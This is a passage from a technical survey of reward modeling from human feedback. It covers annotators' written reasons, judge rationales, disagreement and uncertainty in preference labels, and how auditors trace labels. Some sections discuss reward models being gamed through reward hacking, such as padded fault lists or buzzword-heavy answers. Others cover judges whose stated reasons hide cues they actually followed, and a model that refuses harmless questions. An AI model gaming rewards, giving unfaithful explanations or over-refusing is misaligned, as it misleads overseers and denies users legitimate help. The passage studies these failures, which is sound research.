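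Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write a justification and name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The same kind of model trained to output only the label scored 90.0, and a Bradley-Terry model that used the strength of each preference scored 92.7. They suggest that a model may learn why one answer is better more effectively by working it out itself than by studying people's explanations. They also warn that their dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed form. Training a model to imitate written reasons may be a poor way to use them in any case, because the model learns to reproduce all of an annotator's wording, even the parts that don't matter to the verdict.

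The successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 pairs in 14 languages, according to *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). It has become the usual source of human reasons for experiments with generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues find that on some reasoning tasks these models usually do better than score-only models built from the same base, especially at choosing the best of several answers, though they take longer to run.

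Developers often train generative reward models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the model's critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works better in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the correct answer. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time.

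Their alternative also rewards critiques that match human ones. The reward model first writes its critique and verdict. Another model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the core arguments from this critique and from the human critique, ignoring minor complaints, and measures how far they overlap. The reward is then

- -1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the overlap is 0.5 or less
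- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the overlap is above 0.5

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The measure of overlap is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Here P is the share of the model's arguments that match human ones, and R is the share of the human arguments that the model found. Suppose a person named two core faults. If the model names three, including both of these, P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the model earns the bonus. If only one of its three matches, F1 is 0.4 and it doesn't. Using R alone would let the model earn the bonus by listing every fault it could think of, and the researchers did find that this measure tended to encourage reward hacking.

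Most preference data has no human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore train another model to predict the reward, using the pairs that do have critiques, and apply it to the rest. They keep updating this model as the critiques change during training. They also tried the simpler approach of giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques and the plain reward elsewhere, but this did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. A developer who has reasons for only part of a dataset therefore can't simply add them to the reward for that part.

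A 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% on seven tests when trained with the full method, and 61.6% when the researchers removed the reward for critiques. (They print the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%.) The effect on a policy was larger. In comparisons judged by four other models, a policy trained with this reward model won 52% and lost 39% against one trained with a verdict-only reward model. It also wrote shorter answers.

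Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict, so a judgment gets no reward if the verdict is wrong or none of the reasons match. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict.

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues train a reward model to turn a rejected answer into the preferred one and to leave a preferred answer unchanged. Suppose the policy writes "The Earth is closer to the sun in summer" and the reward model's version begins "The Earth tilts towards the sun". The tokens "The" and "Earth" each get +1 because the two versions agree. The token "is" gets -1 because the reward model would have written "tilts". Each later token gets 0 if the reward model would have written the same token and -1 if not.

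The text that Zhou and colleagues call language feedback is a correction that locates the fault without explaining it. It requires no extra annotation because every preference pair already contains the preferred answer. In a test on summaries of dialogues, ordinary PPO increased a 7-billion-parameter model's average length from 147 to 164, while training with the token-level rewards left it at 145. When GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the starting model, the policy trained with token-level rewards had a win rate of 81%, compared with 54% for ordinary PPO.

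### How often correct verdicts have unsound reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often judges chose the right answer but missed the main reason for preferring it. These are some of their results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
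| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B, a specialized reward model | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges are about equally accurate, but the quality of their reasons varies enormously. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is suspect because the researchers also used it to write the reference reasons and to decide whether the other judges' reasons matched them. It based the reference reasons on human comments for HelpSteer3 but on the correct label alone for two other datasets, so the reasons for those two necessarily came after the choice.

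The measured rate of unsound reasons behind correct verdicts depends heavily on the method. Lai and colleagues found a rate of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the model's critiques directly with human ones and found 26.1%, along with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used a stricter measure. They split each human explanation into separate points and counted how many a judge recovered, letting each of the judge's reasons match only one point. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. That doesn't mean 60% of its reasons were bad, because each model could give only five reasons, some human explanations contained up to seven points, and a reason can be valid even if the human evaluator didn't mention it.

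Unsound reasons seem to matter for training. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which are about equally accurate. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On other tests, the policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. Across the reward models they tried, the trained policy's performance had a correlation of only 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.95 with the share of judgments that had both a correct verdict and sound reasons. They tried only a few reward models, most of them closely related, so the 0.95 is probably less precise than it looks.

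Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way recovered 21% of the points humans made, down from 25% before. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised recovery to 37% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. The researchers call the original problem "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and a judge can learn a shortcut without pretending anything.

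### Whether people know their own reasons

These experiments treat the reasons people give as the standard, which is questionable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little or no access to the causes of their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices with plausible theories about what makes stockings good, in which case an onlooker with the same theories would give the same explanation.

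Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many of the experiments were unfair to the participants, because the researchers found the causes by comparing groups, while each participant had seen only one condition. Smith and Miller thought it more useful to ask when people have access to their reasons than whether they do. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a partial answer, arguing that people can report what they are attending to during a task fairly reliably, but report less reliably when asked for causes afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks later questioned the stocking study. Shoppers who looked from left to right may have judged the last pair the best, so "better quality" could have been an accurate report of the immediate cause, even though position influenced that judgment.

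The replies are a good reason to have evaluators note faults as they read, instead of asking them for an explanation at the end. They don't show that evaluators can detect everything that influences their judgment.

Only 5.9% of the HelpSteer2 justifications mention stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mention whether an answer agreed with the user or matched the user's style, although earlier research found that such things substantially influence people's judgments. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues credit their instructions, which told annotators to focus on substance. But the annotators may also have been like the shoppers and responded to style without knowing it. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. This could be an effect of position, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing annotators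 the same pairs in both orders could settle the matter, which reading the justifications can't do.

### Whether models' explanations are faithful

A model's rationale usually fits its verdict even when the verdict is wrong, so a coherent rationale is poor evidence that the verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people rationales written by model judges, without the prompt or the answers, and asked which answer the judge had preferred. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers could identify the verdict from 87% of the rationales. They inferred the answer that the human annotator had preferred from only 2%.

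Asking model judges for rationales didn't reliably improve their verdicts. When twelve judges assessed all five criteria together, writing rationales first raised their average agreement with people by 1.4 points on a 100-point measure, but when they assessed each criterion separately, it lowered agreement by 1.5 points. The gains when assessing the criteria together came mainly from weak models that also became better at giving a readable verdict.

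Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question, which can be tested by changing what the judge sees and checking whether the verdict changes. If a judge reverses its choice when the order of the answers is swapped, its stated reasons can't be the whole explanation, because they describe content that hasn't changed. The twelve judges kept their verdicts after a swap in only 65% of cases on average, although the best did so in 87%. Chance could explain some of the reversals, because each judge answered only once in each order. The planted cues described earlier are more direct evidence of unfaithful explanations, because judges followed them without acknowledging them.

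Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, ran the opposite test by changing the content. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important fault or strength changed, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. In 34.0% of cases, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model repeated a claim that was no longer true. Training it to give better reasons reduced this to 11.1%. The trained model's explanations depend more closely on the answers, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the explanations describe how the model reached its verdict. The model could update its explanation correctly and still choose on other grounds.

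### What an unfaithful reason is good for

A specific reason can be checked even if it isn't what caused the evaluator's preference. If an evaluator says they preferred answer B because "Answer A is over 100 characters", but the real cause was B's emojis, anyone can still count the characters in A. "B is more helpful" can't be checked this way and adds almost nothing to the verdict. A reason is most useful when the evaluator quotes the words they object to and says what is wrong with them.

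Recording people's reasons also makes it easier to check a model's reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues took 49 critiques that people had marked as correct or incorrect and had models mark them too. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched the human ones 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini's matched 49% of the time. When the models compared each critique's core arguments with those in a human critique, the match rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the improvement didn't require anyone to know what had really caused the human verdicts.

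An evaluator who favors one answer for a bad reason can mislead without saying anything false, by mentioning only the other answer's real faults. Sun and colleagues therefore score a rationale on whether its claims are true and follow from the evidence, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether it gives enough support for the verdict. The total is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so a thorough rationale can't fully make up for a false claim.

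A rationale's support for a verdict is scored by assuming the worst about any criterion it doesn't mention. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and completeness 0.4, and each is scored from +1 (A is clearly better) to -1 (B is clearly better). If the rationale shows that A is clearly more accurate but doesn't mention completeness, the worst case for A is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2. This is above zero, so the rationale justifies choosing A. If the rationale shows only that A is clearly more complete, the worst case is 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2, so it doesn't justify choosing A.

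Scores like these also help in training. Sun and colleagues trained the Llama model to prefer the better-justified of two judgments that reached the same correct verdict. Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised the share of comparisons the model judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Verdict labels could not have taught this preference, because both judgments in each pair had the same label. However, the scores depend on models that extract and check the claims, and those models make mistakes.

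A developer who stores reasons should also record who wrote them and whether they were written before or after the verdict. A reason inferred from the label is only a hypothesis about the judgment. To find what caused the judgments, an auditor also has to look at evaluators' behavior, for instance by comparing the stated reasons with the features that predict their choices.

### The cost of written reasons

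Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour. Each comparison took about 12 minutes, so it cost about $5, not counting review, and produced verdicts on five criteria, each with a rationale of about 30 words. At that rate, one annotator's judgments on a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $200,000. At the same wage, one of the quick video comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' work would cost about three cents. Much of the difference comes from reading and fact-checking long answers, which a careful evaluator has to do even without writing anything. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that having to give reasons makes annotators more careful, so part of the money may buy better labels.

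A reward model uses more computing time when it gives reasons for its scores. Writing a justification may take hundreds of tokens, while outputting only a score takes about as much work as generating a single token. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding critiques increased the time for one training step from 156 to 196 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 655 to 766 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter one. These figures apply when the system scores some critiques while it is still generating others. Without this overlap, the steps took 289 and 874 seconds.

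Developers may not need human critiques for every pair. In the same experiments, predicting the reward for pairs without critiques worked about as well as having human critiques for all pairs. The researchers caution that this may not hold when the pairs without critiques differ from those with them.

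## Recording uncertainty and disagreement

Criteria, identities and reasons still don't show how firm a judgment is. A middling score or a split vote can have five sources:

| Source | In the seasons example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's doubt | An evaluator thinks the answer is accurate but isn't sure of the physics | Ask how confident they are |
| Chance variation | An evaluator says "yes" today and would say "no" tomorrow | Ask the same person again |
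| Persistent disagreement | One evaluator always wants more detail and another always wants less | Ask several people, each more than once |
| A tie, or a question with no answer | Two answers are equally good, or the better one depends on the reader's age, which nobody stated | Offer "tie" and "can't say" as options |
| The reward model's ignorance | The policy answers in verse, and the reward model has never scored a poem about astronomy | Compare several reward models' scores |

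*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the reward model has learned, and it shrinks with more training data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the spread in the judgments themselves, which we can estimate better with more data but can't remove.

Strength of preference is different from certainty. One evaluator can be certain that A is slightly better because B has a typo, while another can be unsure whether A is much better or much worse because that depends on a fact they can't check. Bradley-Terry scores don't distinguish between the two. If 95% of evaluators pick the version without the typo, the formula puts it 2.94 points ahead, even though they think the difference is minor. MultiPref recorded strength separately by asking annotators whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better.

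### What forced choices reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which sources of disagreement a developer can tell apart under different ways of asking. They consider one comparison at a time. Each evaluator has some chance of answering A, some chance of answering B, and some chance of answering "neither", which covers ties, refusals and questions with no answer. Let m be an evaluator's chance of A minus their chance of B, so it runs from -1 to +1, and let a be their chance of "neither". Three quantities then describe the whole population:

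- **Average direction, μ:** the average of m.
- **Persistent disagreement, τ:** the variance of m between evaluators.
- **Share of non-binary responses, α:** the average of a.

τ is not the spread of the recorded answers. If everyone tosses a fair coin, the answers split evenly, but every evaluator has an m of 0, so τ is 0.

Most preference data comes from anonymous forced choices, in which evaluators must pick A or B and nobody records who picked what. Suppose that evaluators who would have said "neither" toss a fair coin. The share who pick A is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends only on μ. If 70% pick A, μ is 0.4, and the data contain nothing more about τ or α than these limits:

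0 ≤ α ≤ 1 - |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 - α - μ²

When μ is 0.4, the share of non-binary responses could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. If that share is 0, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

An evaluator can't lean towards an answer more often than they choose one, so |m| ≤ 1 - a. Averaging this over evaluators gives the limit on α. Since m lies between -1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m² can't exceed 1 - α. That average equals τ + μ², which gives the limit on τ.

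Every combination inside the limits is also possible. τ is 0 when all the evaluators are identical, and it is largest when they are divided into people who always say A, people who always say B and people who always say "neither". Mixtures of these two populations cover everything in between, and they all produce the same forced choices, so collecting more of those labels would not help tell them apart. If the right action differs between two of these populations, any rule that uses only the forced choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

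### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Asking the same evaluator twice reveals τ. Code A as +1 and B as -1, and multiply two answers together. If they come from different evaluators, the product averages μ². If they come from the same evaluator, it averages μ² + τ, because the same m enters twice. Two answers disagree when their product is -1, so the chance of disagreement is (1 - average product)/2:

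disagreement between different evaluators = (1 - μ²)/2

disagreement of an evaluator with themselves = (1 - μ² - τ)/2

difference = τ/2

The persistent component is therefore twice the gap between the two rates. Repeating the comparison gives no further information about α, because an evaluator who sees a tie but has to pick a side chooses at random each time, just like one who is guessing. Letting evaluators abstain reveals α directly, but it can't reveal τ if each person answers only once.

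A 50-50 split shows why a developer needs both:

| | Everyone guesses | Two fixed camps | Everyone sees a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ, τ, α | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Forced choices | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B |
| Different evaluators disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same evaluator disagrees with themselves | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers with "neither" allowed | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B | 100% neither |

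When raters split over which of two responses is better, they may be guessing, they may fall into two camps with different preferences, or the responses may be tied. Asking the same raters again distinguishes the two camps from the other cases, and letting raters abstain distinguishes the tie. Guessing calls for more careful labeling, two camps call for a model that adapts to the user, and a tie calls for a clearer question or leaving the pair out of training.

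Evaluators may not break ties as evenly as a fair coin would. If everyone sees a tie but picks the first answer 70% of the time, and A always comes first, the forced choices look like a 70% preference for A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when nobody knows how evaluators break ties, forced choices can't even determine μ. They also show that a single "neither" button gives only the combined total of ties and unanswerable questions, so a developer needs two buttons to separate them.

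Asking an evaluator the same question twice also assumes that the two judgments are independent once the evaluator's fixed tendencies are taken into account. If an evaluator guesses the first time and repeats the guess from memory, it will look like a settled view. Leaving a gap between the two questions and swapping the order of the answers being compared should help. Even consistent disagreement between evaluators may come from reading the instructions differently, not from different values.

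### How many repeats it takes

The simulation in the same paper covers 360 comparisons in three groups of 120. The groups share the same values of μ but differ in τ and α. When τ and α are both 0.02, the right action is to average out the noise. When τ is 0.35, it is to personalize, and when α is 0.35, it is to ask for more information. Each comparison has 512 forced choices, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and an equal number of answers with abstention allowed.

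A simple threshold rule reliably found the cases for averaging, personalization and asking further only when the feedback included both repeats and abstention. With repeats alone, it found the cases for personalization but missed those for asking further, and with abstention alone it did the reverse. The rule for forced choices alone always chose averaging, so it was right a third of the time by design.

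This evidence is entirely synthetic. A program generated the answers from the model used in the proofs, so the simulation checks the algebra but does not test whether real evaluators behave as the model assumes.

The paper's formulas require about 20,000 repeated pairs per comparison to guarantee the right action on all 360 comparisons with 95% probability. That is a worst-case bound, and the simulation did well with far fewer, but no developer will routinely ask 64 people the same question twice.

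A developer can get a cheaper but still useful figure by averaging over the dataset. Suppose different evaluators disagree on 27% of comparisons, and evaluators who repeat a sample of comparisons contradict themselves on 15%. The gap is 12 points, so τ averages about 0.24. Repeating a tenth of the comparisons would add about 10% to the cost of collecting one label per comparison. The average wouldn't identify which comparisons divide people, but it would show whether they are common enough to be worth looking for.

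### Disagreement in real preference data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only combined labels. With the creators' support, they obtained and released the individual labels. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, and on 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs where the annotators had only slight preferences or saw ties. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

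The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one. Length was the most common cause, found in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In about a fifth of the pairs, the prompt could be read in more than one way. Factual and other errors contributed to disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, both responses were refusals, but annotators ranked them differently.

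Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but each judgment of a pair came from a different person, so by the theorem above we can't tell how much of the disagreement would remain if the same people judged the pairs again. For example, someone who prefers the longer answer today might be indifferent to length tomorrow.

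### Soft labels

The simplest way to use disagreement in training is a *soft label*, the share of evaluators who preferred an answer. If three of four prefer A, the soft label is 0.75, while a majority vote gives a *hard label* of 1. With soft label c and predicted probability p, the penalty is

-c × log(p) - (1 - c) × log(1 - p)

which is smallest when p = c. With c at 0.75, the best score difference is log(3), or about 1.10. With a hard label, the penalty keeps falling as the difference grows, so this pair alone would push it up without limit. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, hard labels treat preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

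A soft label can come from counting votes or from asking evaluators for probabilities, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes. The developer should record which method was used. Seven votes out of ten and one person who is 70% sure both give 0.7, but the votes may reflect a lasting disagreement among evaluators, while the single report reflects one person's doubt.

Individual votes can always be turned into a soft label, so storing them loses nothing. A developer can also train on them directly. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with hard labels drawn at random from the same annotators' votes. The two have the same training objective on average, but the random draws add noise to training steps when annotators disagree, and the noise grows with the disagreement.

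Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B reward models on majority labels and, separately, on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Even the models trained on every label scored pairs on which annotators disagreed much like pairs on which they agreed. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average gap between the answers of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 0.86 when most saw a tie, and 1.34 when they were sharply divided. Soft labels alone probably wouldn't have fixed this, because training on them has the same average objective as training on every label.

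Even if a reward model learns a division of opinion perfectly, training can still erase it. If 70% of people prefer A to B, A should score log(7/3), or about 0.85, higher. In the ideal trained policy, the odds of A over B are the starting odds times exp(0.85/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the starting odds are equal, the policy writes A seven times for every three times it writes B when β is 1, and about 4,800 times for every B when β is 0.1. With no penalty, the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, whatever the minority prefers, which Raheja and Pochhi call *preference collapse*.

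### Reward models that output a distribution

A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together, so a pair that sharply divides annotators looks the same as one they consider about equal. A model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, like the distributional preference learning described earlier, can in principle tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on all the annotators' labels and measured how well they distinguished pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. The new models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

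Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, cite a less encouraging result, a 2025 study by Frick in which a reward model of this kind only matched Bradley-Terry. They also point out that comparisons can't determine the size of the standard deviations. Suppose answers A and B have means of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that A wins 76% of the time. If the means are 20 and 10 and the standard deviations are both 10, the prediction is still 76%. A developer may therefore read a standard deviation as an amount of disagreement when its size is an accident of training.

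Their remedy is to add two coarse labels for each answer, showing whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Let the bars be t1 and t2, and let z1 and z2 be the number of standard deviations by which the answer's mean exceeds each bar. Then

standard deviation = (t2 - t1)/(z1 - z2)

mean = t1 + standard deviation × z1

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and answers like this one clear the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time. On a normal curve, 84% corresponds to a z1 of about 1 and 50% to a z2 of 0, so the standard deviation and the mean are both 1.

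Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets with divided preferences, both in predicting preferences and in training a policy with PPO. Existing datasets rarely include ratings of "good", "acceptable" and "bad", so they derived these from the scores of other reward models and model judges. Their method fixes the scale mathematically, but how well the resulting spread matches the spread among people depends on how well those scores stand in for human ones. Collecting these ratings from the original evaluators would take little extra work.

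### A reward model's ignorance

A standard deviation learned from people's judgments doesn't show whether the reward model's score is reliable. To estimate that, researchers often train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their scores differ. Because the models learned from the same data, their scores should agree on outputs similar to it.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four methods of estimating the uncertainty in reward scores: an ensemble of small scoring layers on one shared language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, random removal of parts of a DPO-trained model, and a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in a single scoring layer. Each method gives an answer a score and an interval around that score. A prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. The researchers trained on three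 preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

No method consistently performed best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

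*RewardUQ* also measures *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. For the two models examined closely, the average error in the predicted probabilities was below 0.1, and the error in the bounds was below 0.01. The second figure counts an error only when the true rate falls outside the bounds, so a method that always gave very wide bounds would score perfectly and be useless. For this reason, *RewardUQ* has a separate ranking score that favors confident, correct predictions. It doesn't test any of the methods in reinforcement learning.

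Only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so one reward model in an ensemble may score everything 100 points higher than another. This would look like enormous uncertainty even if the two agree on every comparison. Adding a term to the training loss that keeps each model's scores centered on zero helps avoid this problem.

### Penalties on uncertain rewards

Once a reward has an uncertainty attached, training can discount it. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule for this by imagining an adversary who shifts probability towards the lower possible rewards, at a cost set by β. The reward to use in training is then

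-β × log(average of exp(-r/β))

where the average runs over the possible rewards r. As β grows, this approaches the ordinary average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose ten reward models score a suspicious answer. Eight give it 1 and two give it 0.

| β | Average | Full rule | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Lowest score |
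|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | -0.09 | 0 |

With β at 0.1, the shortcut gives the answer a lower score than any of the ten models did, because the models' scores are far from normally distributed. A developer who stored only the scores' mean and variance couldn't apply the full rule.

Penalizing uncertainty is a cautious choice. Reversing the penalty's sign turns it into a bonus for uncertainty, which some methods use to make a policy explore. The penalty also works only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Models in an ensemble can also make the same mistakes, and if all ten give high scores to confident nonsense, their agreement offers no protection. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but they cite earlier ones in which cautious rules reduced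 reward hacking. They also cite one in which taking the lowest score did worse than averaging when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the discount into GRPO. In its example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets a spurious 20. The group's average is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of -0.15 and the bad one +1.66.

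Their reward model outputs a range of possible rewards, and they treat a wide range as noise. They estimate the true variance S by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, then calculate

advantage = S/(S + the answer's noise variance) × (its reward - the group's average)/√S

If the bad answer has a noise variance of 97 and the other three have 1 each, S is about 19, and the bad answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.41. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from -0.15 to about -0.22. The formula still compares the good answer's reward with an average of 9, which the spurious reward inflated, so training still makes the good answer less likely. An obvious next step would be to use a weighted average that discounts the spurious reward.

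Pan and colleagues tested the intervals by checking how well the reward model predicted recorded scores on the half of the test answers it was most confident about. On HelpSteer, it explained 54.3% of the variance, compared with 52.7% for the best rival method. A model without uncertainty estimates, tested on a random half of the answers, explained 35.7%. On two other datasets, the reward model beat the best rival by 2.4 and 3.0 points. Pan and colleagues also report less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments cover only reward prediction, and they leave wider tests of policy training to future work. The intervals are guaranteed only for outputs like those used to calibrate them, and training moves a policy away from those outputs.

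A discount can also do harm if it targets the wrong kind of uncertainty. Caution makes sense when a range is wide because the reward model has never seen anything similar. But if the range is wide because half of users love the answer and half dislike it, the discount pushes the policy towards answers that nobody dislikes. Developers can also make better use of uncertainty about unfamiliar outputs by using it to choose which comparisons to pay people for next.

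### When averaging is enough

A skeptic could say that recording uncertainty and disagreement is unnecessary. People are bad at judging their own confidence, so stated confidence adds noise, and if individual labels are unreliable, the developer can collect more and average them.

Averaging works well against chance variation. If each evaluator independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of eleven 92%. Random guessing doesn't change which answer the majority tends to favor either. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who sometimes judges in earnest and sometimes labels at random. If 90% of earnest judgments favor A and 40% of all labels are random, A still gets 74% of the labels. With enough labels, the majority will almost certainly favor A, although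 its share understates the 90% preference in earnest judgments.

A developer can simply average the labels if they only want to know which answer most people prefer and their evaluators make independent mistakes. Collecting more labels doesn't remove mistakes that evaluators share, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. It doesn't remove real disagreement either. If 70% of evaluators always prefer a short explanation of the seasons and 30% always prefer a long one, more votes only make the developer surer that most people prefer the short one. The 30% are not a measurement error, and a policy that asked users how much detail they wanted could satisfy both groups.

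The complaint about stated confidence is fair, but developers can partly correct for it. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of social media posts about rumors, includes annotators' confidence in their labels. One of its methods rescales each person's confidence according to how often they agree with others. This suits tasks with right answers but could be a mistake for preferences, because someone who consistently holds a minority preference would look just like an overconfident annotator. Repeating questions avoids this problem because it shows whether evaluators' answers change, which doesn't depend on how well they judge their own confidence.

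## What each level of detail lets an auditor check

Suppose a developer's new model refuses harmless questions, and an auditor wants to know whether the training feedback is to blame. In the feedback file, the auditor finds a preference label that favors a refusal over a useful answer. Four questions then matter:

1. Can the auditor reproduce the label from what the developer stored?
2. Can the auditor trace it to a particular decision?
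3. Was that decision correct?
4. Did it affect the trained model?

Reproducing a label means recalculating it from stored inputs. Having a person or a model judge the answers again doesn't count, because it produces a new judgment.

With the full table of judgments for the seasons answer, an auditor can recalculate the reward of 1/3 and see that it would have been 2/3 if evaluator 3 had called the answer accurate. The table can't show whether evaluator 3 was right, which is a question about astronomy. To learn whether the judgment affected the model, the auditor has to retrain the model without it. One judgment among thousands will rarely make a measurable difference, so in practice the auditor changes a whole group of labels and compares the models trained with and without the change.

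Each row below adds something to the record in the row above it:

| What the developer stored | Reproduce the label? | Trace it to a decision? | Check the decision? | Test its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | No | No | No | No |
| Prompt, outputs and label | No | Only patterns across many labels | Only the overall verdict | Yes, by retraining |
| Criterion results and aggregation rule | Yes | To a criterion | Yes, against the output | Yes |
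| Evaluator's identity or version | Yes | To an evaluator | Also against the evaluator's other judgments | Yes |
| Reasons | Yes | To a stated reason, which may not be the real one | Yes, if the reason is specific | Yes |
| Intermediate decisions and the rules that connect them | Yes, starting from smaller steps | To a single step or rule | Yes, step by step | Yes |

The last column hardly changes, because retraining needs the starting model, the training settings and a list of which labels went into which run. A more detailed record mainly helps the auditor choose which labels to change.

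### What bare labels reveal in bulk

Many preference datasets contain only prompts, outputs and labels, but thousands of labels together can show a pattern. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for such patterns without guessing them in advance. They analyzed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because their method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is right.

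The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This step doesn't use the labels, so it shows which preferences the dataset could measure. If the two answers in every pair contain the same number of emojis, labeling the pairs can't show whether people like emojis.

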